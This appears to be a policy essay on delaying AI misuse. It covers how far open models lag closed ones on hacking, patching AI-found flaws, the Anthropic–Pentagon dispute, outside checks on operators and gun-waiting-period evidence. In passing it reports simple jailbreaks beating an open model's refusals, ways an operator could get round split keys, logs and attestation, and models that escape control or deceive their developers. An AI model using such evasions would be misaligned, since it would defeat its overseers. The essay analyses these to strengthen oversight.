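Obtaining the data is the step in retraining that outsiders are most likely to notice. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on a collection that its creators share only with people who register. An attacker who needed that collection would have to request it at the start of the conversion, when there is still time to ask questions. Maiwald and colleagues also conclude that filtering may have to be combined with controls on the models or on the data needed to retrain them. Controls on data have to be in place before the data spreads, and it is already too late for most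 protein sequences. Without such controls, an outsider would have to notice the computing itself, and nine hours on a rented chip looks much like any other customer's job.

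## The months before open models catch up

Retraining an open-weight model takes hours and happens in private, so any useful warning has to come before the model's release. Outsiders usually get this warning because the most capable models have so far been closed, and an open-weight model of similar ability has followed some months later. During those months, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do, while the closed model's provider can still refuse requests, keep logs and suspend accounts.

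This interval is also a lead time, but for society rather than a single deployment. It starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous capability and ends when anyone can download a model that has it. In that time, society has to make changes outside the model, such as repairing software, training staff or adding backup power.

### Four to seven months

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In each case, its testers looked for a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counted the months between the two releases.

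The test used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones suited to someone with ten years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model five months older.

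The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then made no further progress, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not the most capable model at hacking even in its own time. On this test, V4-Pro was therefore further behind than the headline figure, which describes the best open model.

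AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may be poor at long-term planning rather than hacking. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. More importantly, the open models matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

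### Is the gap shrinking?

In separate tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, but rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. On that index, its *Open-weight models* lists an average gap between open and closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For hacking alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months, using Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found a gap of 3.4 months on a different general index. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from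 tests with secret ones.

| Source | Ability | Open models compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, October 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 |
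| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | Many | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, secret tests | Many | 8–10 |

Only AISI's figures show the gap narrowing. Epoch's general estimate rose by a month, and the LessWrong essay finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025. The difference between scores on public and secret tests also suggests that some open models are less capable than their public scores imply, perhaps because their developers train with the public tests in mind.

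Changes of a month or two in the gap are small compared with the measurement error. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, at 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was less than seven weeks older. Some of the error probably affects all the models alike, so comparisons between them are more precise than the interval implies. The evidence supports a gap in hacking ability of roughly four to seven months in 2026. This is probably shorter than in 2025, with no sign of a steady decline since.

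The gap also depends on the task. After the July estimate, the British and American institutes jointly tested another open model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser, but well behind the leading US models. GLM-5.3 then came close to the April jump on at least one test. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which was less than five months older.

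Completing a whole attack is harder for open models than producing a new exploit. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the firm's best result for an open model, but it trailed the leading closed ones. A defender worried mainly about new exploits should plan for the shorter gap, because a human attacker can supply the steps the model can't complete.

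### What to do with the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should concentrate on using these months well. She points out that training the best model of the day costs more and more, while reproducing any given level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies able to train the largest models, but each year it gets harder to keep a fixed ability scarce, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

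She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. By her account, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI put that lag at a year or less.

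Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and gives two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, which adds to conversion time, or researchers can forecast it earlier, which cuts detection time if the forecast is good. Forecasting restricts nobody, but it helps only if the people who must prepare believe the forecast. Toner favours limited delays and opposes trying to prevent the spread of a capability indefinitely.

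She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new dangers may arrive together, or the necessary changes may prove too hard. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer early without any new release to signal the change.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort the preparations by following a harm through five stages: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Friction on a deployment acts on the first two stages. Adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the other three by helping society avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

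The examples below come from the paper's discussion of attacks on power, hospitals and other essential services. The paper gives no timings, so those in the last column are rough judgements.

| Kind of measure | Aim | Examples | Within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make attacks harder or riskier to attempt | Agreements to trace and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders | Some detection, but few new agreements |
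| Defend | Make attempted attacks fail | Using AI to find and repair flaws; sharing warnings | Yes, where updates are automatic |
| Remedy | Limit the damage from successful attacks | Backup power; drills for restarting a grid; compensation | Drills, but often not new equipment |

Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. Few institutions are used to acting within four to seven months. Software repair is one of the few defences that can sometimes be completed that quickly, so it is a good test of whether the buffer is usable.

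### Ten thousand flaws

Anthropic ran a large trial of this idea in 2026. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, it kept the model from the public and gave selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the programme helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers could get a model of similar ability.

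AI models can find software vulnerabilities very quickly. In an earlier project with Mozilla, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, nearly a fifth as many high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025. It sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148.

Somebody still has to confirm each of the 10,000 flaws found, write a repair, release it and get users to install it. If the work were spread evenly over five months, it would come to about 67 repairs a day. A large software company can add staff, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may fall behind.

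The count can also overstate the danger. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that some of the bugs would give an attacker full control only when combined with others. Fixing one bug in such a chain may therefore stop an attack, at least until the attacker finds a replacement.

Open-source projects often publish a fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 on six Firefox releases from September and October. The model produced a working attack on each in under two days, for about $1,000 in computing.

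Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. If Mozilla published a fix just after one release and included it in the next, users would wait almost seven days for it. An attacker who needed two days to turn the fix into an exploit would have about five days to use it. Conversion time here is shorter than response time, even for an organisation with a capable security team and early access to Mythos Preview. Software that updates once a quarter would leave its users exposed for much longer.

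Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including setting up the test, and a similar amount on Chrome without success, so the experiment doesn't show that any beginner could do this for $1,000. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Both measures would also help with every later model, whatever happens to the gap between open and closed ones.

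Early access also gives some organizations more time than others. A company inside Glasswing could start work in April, while a hospital outside it had to wait for its suppliers to release fixes and then find a time to install them without interrupting care.

### Whether to make the gap longer

The argument for banning open releases of dangerous models, or requiring a licence for them, is that nobody can recall published weights. If one successful attack could kill thousands of people, waiting for evidence of harm could be a terrible policy. Toner attributes the clearest version of this view to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who would track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and build in technical safeguards.

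Such a rule would have to cover the countries that produce the best open models. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 140.8. An American law requiring a licence to publish models would not have delayed GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese, even if the law survived the legal objections to licensing publication.

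Fasano and colleagues object mainly that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The comparison is partly unfair, because Anthropic hosts Claude and can put classifiers around it. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, and Anthropic's position stops short of a ban, though its June statement had already endorsed a statutory power to block unsafe models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this argument, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

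Staged release requires less of developers, and Z.ai has tried a version of it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners early access. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

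Two weeks is enough for two browser updates, but it adds only 7 to 12 percent to a gap of four to seven months. Z.ai also described systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to refuse malicious tasks, but none of these protections would hold for long against someone with the weights.

Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, because it gives society time to adapt. The delay is most valuable if the developer tells defenders what the model can do and lets them use it in the meantime. If the developer keeps the model private for two weeks and then publishes everything at once, most defenders can do little with that time.

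A developer could also let outsiders test the model before deciding whether to publish it. Much of the government testing of open models now happens after release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Results that arrive this late can help warn defenders, but they can't inform the decision to publish. Running a test of the same length beforehand would delay the release by about three weeks, and might reveal a reason to withhold the weights or brief defenders first. Developers and governments would still have to agree on what result should stop a release.

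The White House's voluntary review of new models excluded open-weight ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If the purpose is to catch dangerous capabilities in time, open models need review more than closed ones, because their developers can't recall the weights after release. But including them would be a modest change, because a voluntary review covers only developers who choose to take part.

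People who oppose restrictions can point to real benefits of open models. A company can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to a provider, adapt it to a narrow job and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study it in ways that a hosted model doesn't allow. An open model may also be much cheaper. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Supporters of American open models can also argue that if American companies stop publishing them, users who want these benefits will turn to Chinese models, and attackers will have lost nothing.

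They can also point out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for a ban. It counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

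Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a sign that they no longer think powerful hacking tools can be kept in trusted hands. Capabilities in models that anyone can already download can't be, but new capabilities in closed models still can be for now. Even a month's delay before everyone has them would give browser makers time to release four more updates.

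## Audit records and operators who repurpose their own systems

A company that delays a model's release can end the delay whenever it likes, just as it can exempt itself from its other safeguards. A government with a model on its own servers is in much the same position.

Friction that an operator imposes on itself still slows an employee acting alone and gives managers time to reconsider. But if the head of the organisation wants to repurpose the system, the change may take only as long as editing a setting, and everyone who learns of it works for that person. A safeguard binds the operator only if an outsider holds something the operator can't take back, such as a key needed to make the change or a copy of the audit record.

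### Sharing the key

Anthropic announced in 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. A 2023 Pentagon directive required several senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Such rules restrain a rogue engineer or an overeager project manager. But the Pentagon's approvers all answered to the same secretary, and his deputy could waive the review for urgent military need.

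Cryptography can make an outsider's approval technically necessary. The operator encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key into, say, five shares, so that any three rebuild the key but two reveal nothing. The usual method is to choose a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and give each holder one other point on the curve. Any three of these points determine the parabola, and therefore the key, but two are consistent with every possible key.

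Suppose the operator keeps two shares and gives one each to a court, a regulator and an independent institute. It then needs one outsider's help. If each outsider had a 10 percent chance of giving in to improper pressure, the operator would succeed 27 percent of the time. Requiring four shares, and so two outsiders, would cut that to 2.8 percent. But if each outsider were unreachable 10 percent of the time in a real emergency, the stricter rule would block the operator 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent under the looser one. These figures assume that the outsiders act independently, but a government could threaten all three at once.

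ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, requires at least three of seven trusted volunteers to unlock that system's master key. No leading AI company appears to have given outsiders similar control over its weights. A split key, like a coded lock on a warhead, restrains only people who can't bypass it. An AI developer could bypass it by keeping an unencrypted copy of the weights, since it has them in readable form during training.

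### A log that its owner can't rewrite

An ordinary log is a file that its owner can edit. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every link that follows. The owner could still recompute the whole chain in seconds. To make this detectable, an agency might send the latest hash to a court every evening. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but anyone who later reads the log can use it to check whether the agency has rewritten the entries.

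Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind for the certificates that identify websites. The major browsers reject a certificate without proof of logging, so a company gains little by issuing one secretly. AI systems have no equivalent check, so an owner can leave out an event, enter a false purpose, or run a second copy with no log at all.

### Notice and outside auditors

US law generally requires the president to give Congress 30 days' formal notice before a major arms sale, or 15 for close allies, though the president may waive the wait by declaring an emergency. A similar rule could cover changes to what a government's AI may do. The delay would be purely legal, since the system would work just as well without it.

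AI companies let government institutes and private firms test their models, but the company usually decides what these outside auditors see. An agency's inspector general has much stronger access, with a legal right to the agency's records, but the president can remove the inspector. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

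### Weights that run only on approved machines

Remote attestation lets an outsider check what a distant computer is running. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. When the machine starts, it computes hashes of its software, which can include the model's weights and settings. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, which prevents the operator from replaying an old response. The outsider compares the hashes with an approved list.

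The same check can lock a model to particular hardware. The developer encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. The weights stay in protected memory that even the machine's administrator can't normally read. If someone changes the safety settings, the hashes change and the server withholds the key.

Cloud companies rent out machines with these functions, and recent Nvidia AI chips support them. Since 2024, Apple's devices have sent some AI requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. These systems protect a customer's data from the server's operator, or a developer's model from theft. Using them to let an outsider supervise a government's AI is still at the stage of prototypes and proposals.

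This hardware is also hardest to secure against an owner who has physical possession of it. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestation reports. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, so an outsider relying on attestation would also need sealed cabinets and inspectors to check them. Even a genuine attestation report identifies only the model and its settings. An operator approved to summarise intercepted foreign messages could use the same system to summarise Americans' messages, and the hashes in the report would not change.

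| Mechanism | In use | Prototype or proposal | What an owner could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Two-person access to weights; split keys for internet infrastructure | Outsiders holding shares of a model's key | Keep an unencrypted copy or pressure the holders |
| Tamper-evident logs | Public logs of website certificates | Logs of government AI use, with hashes kept outside | Leave events out or run an unlogged copy |
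| Notice periods | Notice to Congress of large arms sales | Notice of changes to an AI's permitted uses | Declare an emergency or ignore the rule |
| Outside auditors | Model testing; inspectors general | Continuous access to records of use | Limit what they see or dismiss them |
| Remote attestation | Cloud servers, including Apple's | Supervision of the operator itself | Attack the chip, or change only the purpose |
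| Hardware-locked weights | Encrypted models on rented machines | Locks that bind a developer or government | Use an earlier copy or a different model |

### A contract as the only lock

None of these mechanisms protected the limits at the centre of the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used special versions called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

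Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring tool could not block anything. Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" for a new deployment. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force autonomously, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

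The department held that elected and appointed officials, not a supplier, should decide among lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had proposed at a 4 December meeting that officials call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. This would have required approval from two parties, and Michael objected that it put Anthropic in the chain of operational decisions. He had a point about the timing, since a phone call to a company during combat is a poor way to get approval. Approving a whole class of uses weeks beforehand would put soldiers in less danger.

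Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. Neither argument depends on the department having planned either of the prohibited uses, and its request for permission doesn't show whether it would carry them out.

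### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He warned that he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The formal determination followed on 3 March, and a memorandum dated 5 March gave the department 180 days to remove Claude.

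Hegseth used two laws that define supply-chain risk differently. The older one, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without due process. Judge Rita Lin noted that Hegseth's department had first warned that Anthropic could interfere in a live operation, then argued only that an update could be subverted. She blocked the wider bans but left the department free to choose another supplier.

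The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the notice issued under that law. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority held that good intentions were irrelevant because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority reasoned that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions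 the government dislikes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Department of War may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The bans covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business remain blocked.

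If the September ruling stands, it will discourage suppliers from building the mechanisms described above. The department feared that Anthropic could deny service, and the company showed that it could not. A key server that could keep a model locked would give it that power. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about over-restricted models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A lock could avoid that danger by letting the approved version run indefinitely and requiring outside approval only for changes, but this would not satisfy a department that wants to make those changes alone.

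### How the public found out

| Date | Step | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department asks for "all lawful uses" | Press reports in January and February, then court records |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts | The department's published strategy |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses | The company's statement |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | Their social media posts |
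| 2–3 March | Officials write the risk memorandum and determination | The lawsuit |
| 4 March | Michael tells Anthropic that a deal is "very close" | The lawsuit |

Outsiders learned of the change because the department needed the consent of a company that was willing to refuse in public. Officials then chose to publicise the punishment, which Lin took as a sign that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Litigation exposed most of the rest. None of this information came out through an audit trail or a reporting law.

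A more compliant supplier could have agreed in private, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The published order of 9 January would still have revealed the general policy seven weeks before the deadline. Congress could have acted on that warning by writing limits into law, but it passed none in those seven weeks.

The public learned almost nothing about how the department used Claude, except for one known episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, media reports identified the operation as the January one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company.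 Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that the ruling exposes firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The episode suggests that merely asking how the Pentagon uses a product, as an outside auditor must, can also harm a company.

The department also skipped the notice that the 2018 Act normally requires before a company is excluded. It claimed urgency and acted at once, so the requirement gave Anthropic no lead time. The department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, more than two weeks after the determination, and rejected Anthropic's request for reconsideration on 3 June. The appeals court later held that any error had become harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost.

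### Fifteen days, 72 hours, a year

Three state laws require AI developers to report incidents or undergo audits. None was written mainly with a change of permitted use in mind.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Would a change of permitted use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not by itself |
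| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A broadly similar kind of incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | Not by itself |
| Illinois's SB 315 | None; the audit recurs | Every year from 2028 | Probably only if it breaks the developer's published commitments |

Critical incidents under California's law include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft or unauthorised modification of model weights that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. None of these covers a decision by authorised managers to allow a new use. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it would not usually cover a Pentagon programme, even one the developer knew about.

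SB 53 also requires developers to publish a frontier model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions when they release a new or substantially modified model. A private exemption for one customer wouldn't trigger this requirement, because it changes neither the general restrictions nor the model. The law's whistleblower protections may matter more, because an employee who reports a catastrophic risk could alert the state before any reporting deadline passes.

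The deadlines would often be too long even if a change of use did count. If a conversion took twelve hours, and the developer recognised it as soon as it began but used all the time allowed to report it, California would learn of it fourteen and a half days after it was complete and New York two and a half days after. An annual audit would come about six months after the change on average, and almost a year after it if the change was made just after the previous audit.

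Slower changes leave more time to respond. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to replace Claude. If installing a successor for a newly permitted use took that long, a report on day 15 would leave 165 days, while an annual audit would arrive, on average, at about the time the work finished. To catch quick changes, a law would have to require notice of any new permission before it takes effect, with automatic disclosure to a second body if the operator claims an emergency.

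### Records that few people may read

The Pentagon has good reasons not to publish such notices. An enemy could use a list of permitted uses to decide what to prepare for, and a log of prompts could reveal targets or sources. Audits can also conflict with privacy. To prove that an agency used AI to watch Americans, an auditor may need records about the people it watched, and those records would be valuable to a thief or another agency.

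An agency can keep its audit log secret from the public and still let others check it. It could publish how many exceptions it had granted, give a court the log's daily hashes, and open the contents only to cleared auditors. US intelligence agencies already publish yearly counts of some searches for Americans' communications. For Claude Gov, cleared inspectors could have read the existing risk scores without giving Anthropic any view of military operations. They could have used a jump in high-risk prompts to decide where to look.

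These readers would need protection from the agency they inspect, so judges or congressional committees would suit the role better than officials the president can dismiss. Their ways of responding would still be limited. Members of Congress who receive a classified notice generally can't discuss it in public, so they may have to rely on private objections or on the budget, which can take most of a year to pass.

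## Whom friction stops and whom it burdens

Holds, identity checks and outside approvals cost honest people time whether or not anyone is planning harm. The general case for accepting that cost has four premises:

1. Some would-be misusers give up, or make mistakes, when something delays them.
2. They cannot easily get the same help elsewhere.
3. Those who persist leave signs, and someone acts on the signs in time.
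4. The harm avoided is greater than the cost to legitimate users.

Friction could work if enough people gave up, even without monitoring, or if someone caught everyone who persisted, even if nobody gave up. Easy access to another model undermines both, because an attacker who switches can continue where the provider can't see them.

### Waiting for a handgun

The best measurements of how delay affects people come from outside AI. Some US states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting the weapon. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared how deaths changed in states that adopted a waiting period and in other states over the same years, adjusting for poverty, alcohol consumption and similar factors. Waiting periods were associated with 17 percent fewer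 gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. Homicides by other means did not change significantly.

A state that adopts a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so they also looked at a case in which states had little choice. From 1994 to 1998, the federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had none. The estimate was again 17 percent.

Other economists dispute the homicide result. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found a 2 to 5 percent fall in gun suicides but no significant change in homicides. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler studied a six-month surge in demand for guns in 2012 and 2013. They found that purchase delays lowered states' homicide rates by about 2 percent, mainly by reducing impulsive assaults.

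The effect of waiting periods on suicide has held up better. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarises a county-level study by Arnold and Priestley that found gun suicides fell by about 5 percent. In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) estimated a 12 percent fall and found that longer waits reduced gun suicides more.

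| Study | Comparison | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | State laws, 1970–2014 | Down 7–11%, but not in every model | Gun homicides down 17% |
| Luca and colleagues | The Brady Act's 19 states | Down 6% | Gun homicides down 17% |
| Edwards and colleagues | Existence and length of delays | Down 2–5% | No significant change |
| Koenig and Schindler | Demand surge, 2012–13 | – | Down 2% |
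| Arnold and Priestley | Counties, 1991–2019 | Down about 5% | – |
| Hadah and colleagues | Counties, 1959–2019 | Down 12% | – |

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 12 percent figure. Hadah and colleagues also report that the rate among white people fell by 37 percent, or 14.4 deaths per 100,000. That implies a starting rate of about 39 per 100,000, five times the rate implied by their overall result, even though white people make up most of the population. Also, when states repealed their waiting periods, non-gun suicides rose more than gun suicides, which a gun law can hardly explain.

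RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that guns traced by federal agents in 2018 had an average "time-to-crime", the time from retail sale to recovery by police, of nearly nine years. A minority of buyers could still act within days, and delaying them could be enough to reduce deaths by a few percent. But the objection does suggest that most armed criminals never face a waiting period.

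### Smaller packets of painkillers

In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen) to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Many overdoses were impulsive and involved whatever was in the house. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) found that England and Wales had 765 fewer paracetamol deaths over the next 11 years than expected from earlier trends, a reduction of 43 percent. The reduction was 36 percent on the assumption that deaths would otherwise have stayed level.

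It is less clear whether overdoses became rarer. A recent overview of reviews, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, reports that British hospital admissions for self-poisoning appear to have fallen, by 11 to 31 percent in five of six studies. But the one Oxford hospital Gunnell and colleagues examined treated about 567 non-fatal paracetamol cases annually before the change and 602 annually after it. Their earlier work found that people took fewer tablets, so the smaller packs seem to have made attempts less dangerous, whether or not they prevented any.

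Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, doubted that smaller packs had caused the fall in paracetamol deaths, because deaths from aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly. Aspirin is a poor comparison because its packs shrank too, but antidepressants are a better one because they were available only on prescription. Gunnell and colleagues had data covering a longer period, in which deaths from other drugs fell less than paracetamol deaths and did not drop suddenly in 1998. However, the sudden drop they found in paracetamol deaths disappeared when they dated the change in pack size to January 1998, when the new packs began to appear, and studies in Scotland had found no effect on deaths. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* describes the evidence on deaths as mixed.

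Removing a product altogether may reduce suicides by that product much more than limiting pack sizes does. According to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, suicides by paracetamol in England and Wales fell by 40 percent after the pack limits, while suicides by another painkiller, dextropropoxyphene, fell by 96 percent after a ban. Both figures leave out people who turned to a different method.

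### Impulses and plans

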